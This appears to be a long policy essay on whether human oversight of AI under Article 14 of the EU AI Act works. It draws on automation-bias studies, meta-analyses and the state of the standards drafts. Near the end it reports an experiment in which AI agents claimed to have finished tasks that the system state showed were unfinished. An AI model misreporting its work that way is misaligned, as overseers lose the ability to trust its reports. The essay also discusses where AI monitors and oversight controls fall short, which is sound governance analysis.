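There were already good reasons to doubt that human oversight would work. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that researchers had documented automation bias in aviation long before, and they cite a 2012 systematic review of the problem. They also quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment, referred to experiments showing this, and noted that putting a human in the loop "is not feasible in all cases". The Parliament nevertheless concluded that training,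 safety by design and meaningful oversight could overcome the bias. The final Act's recitals no longer contain that explanation, so a provider will learn very little from the Act about why awareness of the bias matters.

Green (2022) made the most direct challenge in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which compared 41 such policies with research on how people work with algorithms. The policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and Green concluded from the evidence that they mostly can't. He also thought the policies did harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the software's vendor avoid responsibility.

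Green first posted the article in September 2021, five months after the Commission published its draft, and revised it in October 2022. Parliament and Council could have read it well before they adopted the Act in 2024, but their choice is still understandable because they were extending a familiar rule. Langer and colleagues list Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already required some human involvement in automated decisions, and the EU's own data protection law restricts fully automated ones. A proposal to let high-risk systems run without anyone in charge would also have been very hard to defend in public.

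### Whether reviewers notice discrimination

The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran one of the best tests of Article 14. It recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system programmed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice.

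The participants do this kind of work for a living, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from anonymous online volunteers. Their behaviour has at least two possible explanations. They may not have noticed the discrimination, or they may have noticed and gone along with it. Interviews and workshops give some support to the second, because participants often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Article 14's awareness duty might help people who trust the software too much, but it does nothing about a loan officer who sees the problem and thinks overriding the software isn't worth the trouble.

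A third explanation is that a reviewer usually can't see discrimination in a single case. A recommendation to reject one woman with a thin CV may be reasonable. The problem appears only when somebody compares hundreds of recommendations and finds that men with equally thin CVs got interviews. A recruiter who approves files one at a time never makes that comparison, however alert. An auditor who checks rejection rates every month might find the problem quickly, and that would also count as human oversight.

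In the same experiment, fair software reduced gender bias in the final decisions, although the professionals' own prejudices still had an influence. Correcting the software before use helped applicants more in that setting than relying on professionals to correct its advice.

A 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* found a similar weakness among teachers, who accepted wrongly harsh grades from an AI system. Teachers know marking well, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain this.

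The earlier formula for debate's overall gain also works for a single reviewer when a decision has only two possible outcomes. With *e* again for the software's error rate, and *h* and *r* for the shares of wrong and right recommendations that the reviewer overrides, the change in accuracy is

*eh* − (1 − *e*)*r*

A reviewer who can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones overrides both equally often, so *h* = *r*, and the change becomes *r*(2*e* − 1). That is negative whenever the software is right more than half the time. For example, if the software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the reviewer overrides 30% of its recommendations at random, the reviewer corrects three mistakes and introduces 27. To reduce the number of mistakes, the reviewer has to override wrong recommendations more than nine times as often as right ones. If the software is wrong in one case out of 100, the ratio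 has to exceed 99. The more accurate the software, the better the reviewer has to be at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, at least if every mistake counts the same.

### Pooling the experiments

The Joint Research Centre's experiment covered two kinds of decision in two countries. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives a broader view. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The tasks and scoring systems differed, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

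*g* = [(*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*s*] × [1 − 3/(4*N* − 9)]

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of the two groups, *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *N* is the total number of participants. The second bracket corrects for a slight overestimate of the effect size in small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average score in the first group is higher than about 74% of the scores in the second.

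In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covered only experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images and was rare in the earlier collection. The two sets of studies barely overlap.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also tested the AI alone |
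| People with AI, against people alone (95% interval) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. They usually did better than people without AI, and supporters of human review often quote this finding. The loss is larger in the update than in the 2024 analysis, but the intervals overlap, so this isn't good evidence that the problem is getting worse.

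Article 14 applies to organisations that have already decided to use the software, so the relevant question is whether adding a reviewer improves on the software alone. Neither comparison quite answers that question. The first credits the reviewer with the software's contribution. The second is too strict where people outperform the software, because a reviewer who improved on the software but fell short of an unaided expert would count as a loss.

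In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people (*g* = −0.54), but they beat both where people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that shows this contrast when only the task changed and the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy stayed the same.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
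|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Adding a person to the software lowered accuracy by four points on the hotel-review task and raised it by 17 on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. If they are right, requiring a human reviewer by law helps most where reviewers are better than the system, and may lower accuracy where they are worse. Article 14 applies in both cases, and AI is better than most reviewers at a growing number of tasks.

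In the 2024 analysis, tasks that involved choosing between fixed options showed losses (*g* = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something showed a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Approving a loan or rejecting an applicant is a choice between fixed options. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most people picture human oversight. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, but this doesn't show that the division caused them.

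The experiments in both analyses vary enormously, so their averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or bank, and laboratory tasks may not resemble real jobs. In the update, paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants, which suggests that some experiments understate what professionals would gain. AI agents did most of the work for the update, searching 15,495 records, choosing 2,403 to read and keeping 420. Human oversight of this work was fairly light: the three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

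The averages also give every mistake the same weight. A reviewer who prevents one error that would have killed a patient but adds several trivial ones lowers measured accuracy, yet is still worth having. Preventing rare disasters is a large part of what legislators want from human oversight, and experiments with a few dozen cases per person can't measure how well reviewers do it. These experiments provide almost no evidence about the stop button, which is for a system that has visibly gone wrong.

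### Whether reviewers had a chance to learn

In December 2025, Berger, Burton and colleagues argued that these results are too pessimistic. Their paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave participants one session with about 30 cases and no practice, and never told them whether their answers were right. Under those conditions people can't learn when the AI is reliable, so it isn't surprising that they trust it at the wrong moments.

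Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The combination of person and AI tended to do better with this feedback than without it, with a difference in *g* of 0.34, but the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69. The contrast was clearest when the AI explained its advice. Explanations went with a loss when there was no feedback (*g* = −0.31) and a gain when there was (*g* = 0.30), though the estimate of the gain rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. A reviewer who never sees the outcome can't tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one, which would account for the pattern.

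Berger and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational. None of the studies compared participants who received feedback with participants who did not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. The argument is plausible but untested, and a regulator could fund the missing experiment fairly cheaply.

Even if feedback helps reviewers learn, many of those that Article 14 covers won't get it. A bank finds out whether the customers it accepted repay their loans, but never whether those it turned away would have done so. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Berger and colleagues accept that late or unreliable feedback hampers learning. So the experiments without feedback may be fairly realistic models of a recruiter's job, even if they are unfair tests of what people can do. Radiologists get better feedback, since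 a later scan or an operation often shows whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

Feedback could also weaken oversight by teaching reviewers to defer to the AI. In three studies with enough detail to follow participants from case to case, people learned to side with the AI when it was the better performer and they had the information to see this. That raises their average score, but a reviewer who has seen the software be right 500 times in a row has good reason to stop looking closely and may miss the case where it fails.

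### What accuracy does not measure

Some defenders of human oversight would say that all these experiments test the wrong thing, because a person who loses a job or a benefit is entitled to a decision from someone who can listen, take unusual circumstances into account and answer for the result. Green discusses this rationale, which rests on dignity and due process. An inaccurate human may satisfy it even when an accurate machine doesn't.

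The argument is serious and explains why many people would want a human judge even if software made fewer mistakes, but it doesn't justify every form of review. A clerk who approves 400 recommendations a day doesn't listen to the applicants, so they gain nothing from the clerk's presence. Such review can even weaken accountability, as Green warned, because the clerk takes the blame while the vendor and the managers can say that a human decided.

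Protecting dignity and catching errors call for different oversight rules. If the purpose is dignity, the law should guarantee a hearing to anyone who asks for one, and a reviewer who handles only contested cases could spend an hour on each. If the purpose is to catch errors, the reviewer should check the cases where errors are likely, whether or not anyone complains. Article 14 mentions fundamental rights, so dignity may be part of its purpose, but it defines the goal as preventing or reducing risk. Providers should therefore expect authorities to ask whether their oversight reduces risk, and they will need evidence to answer.

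### Checklist or experiment

An authority needs a way to check whether human oversight works, and Langer and colleagues describe two extremes. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist that covers whether the overseer has been trained on the system's limitations, whether they know about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. At the other end, researchers run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and count how many of its wrong outputs the overseers catch and correct.

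A checklist is cheap, quick and familiar from product safety law, but an organisation can tick every item and still have reviewers who catch no errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could have passed such a checklist after an afternoon's training. An experiment measures the outcome the law is meant to produce, but it takes money and expertise. Its results may not apply to other employers, and nobody knows whether the provider should repeat it after every software update or change of staff.

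Suppose a provider wants to show that recruiters catch 80% of the software's mistakes, measured to within five points either way at 95% confidence. The test needs roughly 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246 mistakes. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, the recruiters must review 4,920 files to encounter that many. At six minutes per file, the figure invented earlier, this takes 492 hours. Planting mistakes in half of the files cuts the time to 49 hours, but recruiters who meet an error in every second file will probably look harder than they would at work. A large provider could pay for either version, at least once. A small provider with customers in ten industries might not be able to, and it would have to borrow the recruiters from its customers, who employ them.

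Both methods are hard to apply when a requirement has no clear right answer. Fairness has several definitions that can't all be met at once, and researchers can't count missed errors without knowing which decisions were errors. Laux and Ruschemeier raise the same problem about automation bias. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on the software, an authority has to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many hiring or lending decisions nobody can say.

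They also think the law puts the duty in the wrong place. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, while the deployer must assign people with the necessary competence. Yet the bias has causes that the provider doesn't control, such as workload, motivation and the way an organisation treats staff who disagree with the software. For example, a provider can design an excellent screen, but the company that buys it may give each reviewer only 20 seconds per case.

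Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but the worst cases may produce clear checklist results, because training certificates and stop buttons are easy to supply. Reviewers' behavior would be a better trigger for an experiment. If they accept 99.8% of the software's recommendations, either the software is extremely good or nobody is reading the recommendations, and a short test with planted errors would show which.

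Langer and colleagues warn that without an agreed method, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. Honest companies, meanwhile, cannot tell when they have done enough. The European standards meant to settle this are late.

### What officials said in 2026

While the EU waited for those standards, officials elsewhere began to question human oversight in public. Central bankers and financial regulators worried mainly about volume. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum on 30 June that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". In the speech, *Agents of change*, she called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do, and said that finance may need more sophisticated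 governance and accountability.

Simple arithmetic supports her point. If a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, the bank needs 21 people reviewing for eight hours a day. If the agents take a million actions a day, it needs more than 2,000. For trading, Breeden raised the possibility of automatic guardrails that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse, much as circuit breakers halt a falling stock market. People would decide in advance when the guardrails should act, rather than review each trade.

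On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which proposes 12 practices for banks and other financial firms. Human oversight is the tenth. The FSB says in its *Presentation on the FSB Sound Practices for AI Consultation Report* that the list is a reference for boards and senior managers and is not intended to set an international standard. It also said that AI agents pose a distinct challenge to human oversight, according to CNA's *Agentic AI may require regulatory reform, BOE’s Breeden says*. The limits of human review at scale shaped its recommendations, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

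Using software to monitor software solves the problem of volume, but Engels's estimates give reason to doubt that it can reliably replace human reviewers. A bank that replaced its reviewers with a monitoring model would still have to show that the model catches mistakes.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Accountability gives a firm more reason to look for controls that work than a duty to employ reviewers does. It is less useful when the harm is irreversible or the firm can't pay for the damage.

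Not all financial regulators agree. That same month, officials at the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, told reporters that people should check the results when banks use AI for credit assessments. One of them wanted these checks at many points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. A colleague accepted extensive automation for tasks such as identity checks and fraud detection, as long as banks kept a minimum of human supervision. Their position is closer to Article 14, which will apply to credit scoring in any case.

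In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions before it reported in September. It concluded that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" should not be enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the output, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The committee wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions in British data protection law. Without them, a company can point to a nominal reviewer.

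The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and fewer resources to identify risks. It recommends placing responsibility with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For human oversight, that would sometimes be the developer, who can correct a discriminatory model once for all customers, and sometimes the employer, who decides how much time a reviewer has.

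## When standards bodies standardise and when they decline

Parliament and Council adopted Article 14 without specifying how many of a system's mistakes an overseer should catch or how to measure this. EU product law leaves such details to harmonised standards, so the question went to a committee of technical experts. Such a committee can write a requirement, publish something weaker or leave the subject alone.

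### How a committee decides

CEN and CENELEC created their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. According to Nannini and colleagues, more than 1,000 experts contribute to its standards for the AI Act. The experts write the drafts, and national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, vote on them. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the main stage, the public enquiry, in which these bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment on a draft. Partner organisations such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) can also comment. The working group then deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a final "formal vote".

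Once a standard is finished, the European Commission decides whether to cite it. In a written reply to the Ombudswoman, the Commission listed some of the criteria its officials apply. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. Officials can refuse to cite a poor standard, but they cannot rewrite its technical content.

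The criterion about products fits human oversight poorly, because oversight depends so much on the reviewer's training and workload. A clause requiring hiring software to display a debate could probably satisfy it, but one requiring employers to supply competent judges probably could not, even though the debate would be useless without them.

Committees aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous. An ISO standard passes its main ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so it can pass with ten of forty voting countries opposed.

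### Why agreement is not proof

If manufacturers, trade unions and consumer groups reach consensus on a test procedure, it is probably affordable and clear enough to follow. But nobody in the process has to show that following the standard prevents harm. Committee members may agree on a requirement because it is vague, or because their employers already meet it. They may also have read the same few studies, in which case their agreement adds no evidence beyond those studies.

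Standards bodies can approve a flawed method, as happened in cryptography. In the mid-2000s ISO and the American institute NIST both standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the specification might be able to predict the numbers, and so break the encryption that depended on them. NIST removed the method from its recommendations in 2014. Outsiders found the flaw by attacking the method, which is not part of a committee ballot.

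The outcome also depends on who takes part. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a campaign group complained that big technology companies prevail in JTC 21. The Commission replied that in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also conceded that it holds no official statistics. The committee's membership list doesn't show who employs each expert, and an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. The dispute matters because, as the Commission points out, a standard becomes part of EU law once it is cited.

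### Documents for methods that aren't ready

Standards bodies have long had ways to publish a method without endorsing it as a full standard. The criteria below come from their rulebooks.

| Document | When the body uses it | What it can contain | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC technical specification (TS) | The technique is still developing, or members expect to agree on a full standard later but can't yet | Requirements | The committee reviews it within three years |
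| ISO/IEC technical report (TR) | Members want to share information, such as survey data or the state of the art | Information only, no requirements | No set review date |
| Experimental document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | The specification belongs to a research effort, or engineers need experience before they choose | A complete specification | Experience may justify a standard |
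| NIST draft | The institute wants comments on proposed guidance | Proposed guidelines | A revised draft or a final text, usually voluntary |

A technical specification (TS) needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, while a technical report (TR), which nobody has to follow, needs only a simple majority. In ISO and IEC texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so even a full international standard requires nothing if it never uses "shall".

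The IETF, whose volunteers write the protocols computers use to communicate over the internet, puts more weight on use, and its unofficial motto is "rough consensus and running code". A protocol can enter the first stage of standardisation without much operational experience, but to become a full Internet Standard it needs at least two independent implementations that work together, widespread deployment and successful operation. Engineers can also drop unused features that make the protocol much harder to implement. A similar rule would have removed the rebuttals from a debate standard, since the AI judges in the 2026 experiments reached nearly the same verdicts without them.

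Email provides an example of how Experimental status works. In 2006 the IETF's members couldn't agree on which of two methods to use for detecting forged sender addresses, SPF or Sender ID, so it published both as Experimental and invited people to observe them for two years. The eventual review found that SPF was in wide use and that few people had adopted the features specific to Sender ID. SPF entered the standards track in 2014. The experiment settled which method to standardise, but the review came after six years instead of two, and people could use either method in the meantime.

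Running code is weaker evidence for an oversight system than for an email protocol. An email protocol works if two programs can use it to exchange messages correctly, but two oversight systems from different companies might both run smoothly and miss the same mistakes. An equivalent test for oversight would need independent deployments and a count of the errors that reviewers caught in each.

NIST often publishes a dated draft and asks for comments before revising and finalising it, which makes the draft easy to abandon. Most of its AI guidance stays voluntary even once final. In 2025 it also began a pilot of "zero drafts", preliminary texts that private standards bodies can use as a starting point.

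### What declining looks like

Standards bodies decline to standardise a method by publishing a weaker document, standardising something related or starting no project at all. They seldom announce that the method has failed their test.

The Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC oversees the programme. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Board postponed every new AI proposal that the Commission hadn't asked for until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. The Board acknowledged that some of the proposals met a market need. It postponed them because of limited capacity, not weak evidence, so a supporter of AI debate who proposed a new project would have had to wait however strong the evidence for it.

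Because the standards for the AI Act were late, JTC 21 also approved work on a technical report that tells companies what to expect from them. Internationally, ISO and IEC chose technical specifications for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and for functional safety of AI. For human oversight, they are preparing ISO/IEC 42105. Nannini and colleagues point out that it is guidance, so a provider can't use it to obtain a presumption of conformity.

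A committee that doesn't know which design works may still be able to standardise a way of testing designs. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authority, includes several such projects, among them methods for evaluating computer vision and for measuring how well AI classifies things. None of them dictates how to build the software. A standard for human oversight could likewise specify how many errors to plant in a reviewer's files, how to hide them and how to report the share that the reviewer caught. Supporters of debate, a second recruiter or a simple checklist could then all test their designs in the same way.

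On present evidence, the debate proposal would merit a technical report, which could describe the published protocols and their mixed results. A technical specification would make sense after a successful trial with recruiters, because it would have to set requirements, such as a word limit for the critic and a procedure for when the recruiter disagrees with the software. A full standard requiring debate before every consequential decision would fail the Commission's criteria, because the proposal does not define "consequential".

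Under EU law, however, only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so a company that follows a lesser document, such as a technical specification, gets no presumption of conformity. A committee with an immature method therefore has to choose between publishing a document with little legal value and presenting the method as more settled than it is.

### Standards requested before the methods existed

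The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and revised the request in 2025. The two bodies had not finished any of the standards by the first deadline, in August 2025.

Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and co-wrote *AI Agents Under EU Law*, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for consensus and the novelty of the subject. Smith writes that the EU wanted standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art". Slides held by the Council of the EU also describe the standards as the first of their kind and many of the experts as new to drafting. As a measure of the disagreement, Nannini and colleagues report more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft on risk management alone.

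The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed their technical requirements were and with how the standards fitted together. It also rejected the option of having JTC 21 adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing certifiable standard for managing AI, for the Act's rules on quality management. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses risk to other people. A company could manage risk to its own objectives well, for instance by insuring itself against lawsuits, without doing anything for a rejected job applicant.

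Late standards also burden companies. Smith describes how makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some of their cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. Most providers of high-risk AI would avoid that expense because they may assess their own systems, but each would have to guess what an authority would accept.

### Skipping the formal vote

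In mid-October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed the enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a separate formal vote.

The second measure can leave known problems in a published standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that if the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 will address the comments from the enquiry in the next version. Suppose a consumer group points out that the draft would let a provider satisfy the duty on automation bias with one paragraph in a manual. National bodies could approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC could publish it unchanged, and companies could rely on such a paragraph until a revision appeared. The Commission could still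 refuse to cite the standard, so its check matters more than usual.

Leaders of several of the AI standards projects protested in a letter that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied the same day, 23 October, that the departure was exceptional and would ensure timely delivery, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). ETUC adds that the committee's chair drew up a plan to take the experts' concerns into account.

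Both sides had a point. The enquiry stayed open to every country and stakeholder, so the public kept its main chance to object. But according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), the affected drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Experts found it difficult to agree on these subjects, and a smaller group may agree faster because fewer people are there to disagree. Consensus doesn't prove that a method works, but the slow process of reaching it exposes weak requirements to people with a reason to challenge them.

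### The first standard and the draft on human oversight

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to emerge, and it followed the ordinary procedure. Its working group agreed on the text unanimously, the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the member countries approved it in a formal vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July. The Commission then cited it, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

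CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect by saying it "changes everything". EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, from choosing how to comply with each legal requirement to monitoring products after sale. Like a checklist for human oversight, it doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. It was probably easier to agree on because nobody needed experiments to write it. Nannini and colleagues stress that it depends on the other standards. For example, a provider needs the risk management standard to carry out the part of EN 18286 that deals with risk.

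The others were some way behind.

| Subject | Draft | Public enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 (published) | Closed 22 January 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Until 20 August 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Until 7 October 2026 in Germany |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Expected from September 2026 |
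| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Expected from September 2026 |

In late 2025 a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covered human oversight, logging and transparency. By July 2026 JTC 21 had split these subjects into separate parts, so 18229-1 now covers only logging, and human oversight is in 18229-3. Older guides for companies still give the wrong number for human oversight. According to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German institute DIN published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026, five days after providers would have had to comply with Article 14 under the original timetable.

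EN 18286, on quality management, took effect as a harmonised standard almost nine months after its enquiry ended. At the same pace, the standard on human oversight would be ready around the end of June 2027, five months before providers of stand-alone systems need it. That estimate is optimistic, because EN 18286 went into its enquiry with unanimous support and oversight is a harder subject. Skipping the formal vote would save time, but objections from the enquiry would then have to wait for the second edition. One likely objection is the lack of evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

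### Prudent or harmful

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were late. The rules now apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. They apply to systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

Defenders of the postponement call it prudent. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, as saying it was "not about backing down from the rules". The aim was to have standards and guidelines in place first. This argument is reasonable, because fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a small provider with no standard to follow might spend heavily on an oversight design that an authority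 later rejects. It might then have to rebuild the product again when the standard arrived.

Critics can answer that people bear the risk in the meantime. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes that inspectors can visit a sandwich chain's kitchens unannounced, while the software that screens the chain's job applicants "operates under no equivalent regime". This somewhat overstates the gap, because EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions. Still, developers have 16 more months before they must design hiring software so that recruiters can notice its malfunctions.

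The postponement also gives companies that would prefer not to comply an incentive to delay the standards. They can send experts to the committee, which works by consensus, and their duties are postponed if it finishes late. There is no evidence that anyone slowed the work deliberately, and TRT World mentions lobbying of politicians, not of the committee.

The case for waiting is strong for human oversight, because there was no agreed way to test whether a design works. It is weaker for logging, which the regulation also postponed, because logging is one of the process requirements that can be imposed before there is evidence that a design works. The logging standard was late too, but providers can start keeping reasonable records without it, so the legislators could have let that duty start earlier.

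The Commission could also write common specifications itself. It told the Ombudswoman that it wasn't planning to, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Meanwhile, it preferred to fill gaps with guidance. Writing the specifications would have replaced the committee's consensus with the Commission's judgment, and officials would have faced the same shortage of evidence.

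### Overseeing many agents at once

The shortage is worst for systems in which several AI agents work together. For example, a company might give one agent the goal of resolving a customer's complaint and let it delegate to others that search records, issue a refund and write the email. Nannini and colleagues argue that no standard can currently specify how people should oversee such a group, because nobody could verify compliance.

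Nannini and colleagues start from how people review AI today. A reviewer sees one output, such as a recommendation to reject a loan, and accepts or overrides it. In a chain of agents, most intermediate results never reach a person. The reviewer may see only the final email, long after an agent has issued a refund. Watching every step isn't practical, and testing every combination in advance is impossible. With *k* tools and *n* steps there are up to *k*ⁿ possible sequences, so ten tools and six steps allow a million. The agents' own reports don't solve the problem either. In one experiment that Nannini and colleagues cite, agents claimed to have finished tasks when the computer's state showed they had not.

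To write a testable requirement, a committee would need evidence about what counts as a meaningful point for a person to intervene and how to measure whether people intervene well there. According to Nannini and colleagues, that evidence "does not currently exist in published form". Without it, two competent auditors could inspect the same system and disagree about whether it complied with a clause such as "the overseer shall be able to monitor delegated actions".

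The claim dates from April 2026 and concerns human overseers, so a single good study could start to change it. It also doesn't cover everything a standard might require of agents. Nannini and colleagues themselves explain that some controls are easy to verify because they lie outside the model. For example, an agent that summarises email needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. If the software interface offers no way to send, an auditor can confirm the limit in minutes by trying to send a message. JTC 21 could require such limits now and leave measuring human attention for later.

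If standards bodies leave agents for later, Article 14 will still apply to high-risk agents once the new dates arrive, and each provider will have to defend its own design without a standard. Companies can carry on as before when a standards body declines to standardise a voluntary technique such as debate, but if it declines to explain a legal duty, they still have to comply without the explanation.

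Nannini and colleagues want the evidence to come partly from regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. At present a provider that finds a standard inadequate records the problem in its internal files, and nobody has to tell the standards committee, JTC 21. They propose common reporting forms, direct links between the sandbox authorities and the committee, and comparisons across countries. If providers in five countries all failed to apply the same clause, the drafters would have a strong reason to suspect that the clause was at fault. These measures would be cheap and would catch requirements that nobody can follow, but they would not produce a controlled comparison of oversight methods.

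### The American order of work

The United States began its work on AI agents by asking companies and researchers how to secure them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, made the request on 12 January 2026. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* lists topics including ways to measure an agent's security and to limit and monitor what it can access. The center asked for concrete examples and case studies, and intended to use the replies for voluntary guidelines.

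NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative five weeks later. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out its three strands of work: support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative opened with the January questions and a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and permissions. Comments on the paper were due by 2 April, and the center planned sessions from that month to hear about barriers to adoption in particular industries. Research and guidelines were to follow.

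NIST therefore asked for evidence before it wrote guidance, and no legal duty depends on when it finishes. The EU set legal duties before the supporting standards were written, and it had to amend the law when those standards were late.

The American order has its own weakness in that nothing obliges anyone to answer the questions or act on the answers. The people most likely to reply to a request for information are those who sell agents or the tools to secure them, and NIST learns little about failures from a case study of a successful deployment. The purpose also differs, since the announcement treats security as a condition for confident adoption and American dominance in the technology. None of its three strands covers whether a person can effectively supervise a group of agents. The work on identity and access may still help, because a company can't review an action if it doesn't know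 which agent took it.

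## What earlier safety mandates show about acting too early and too late

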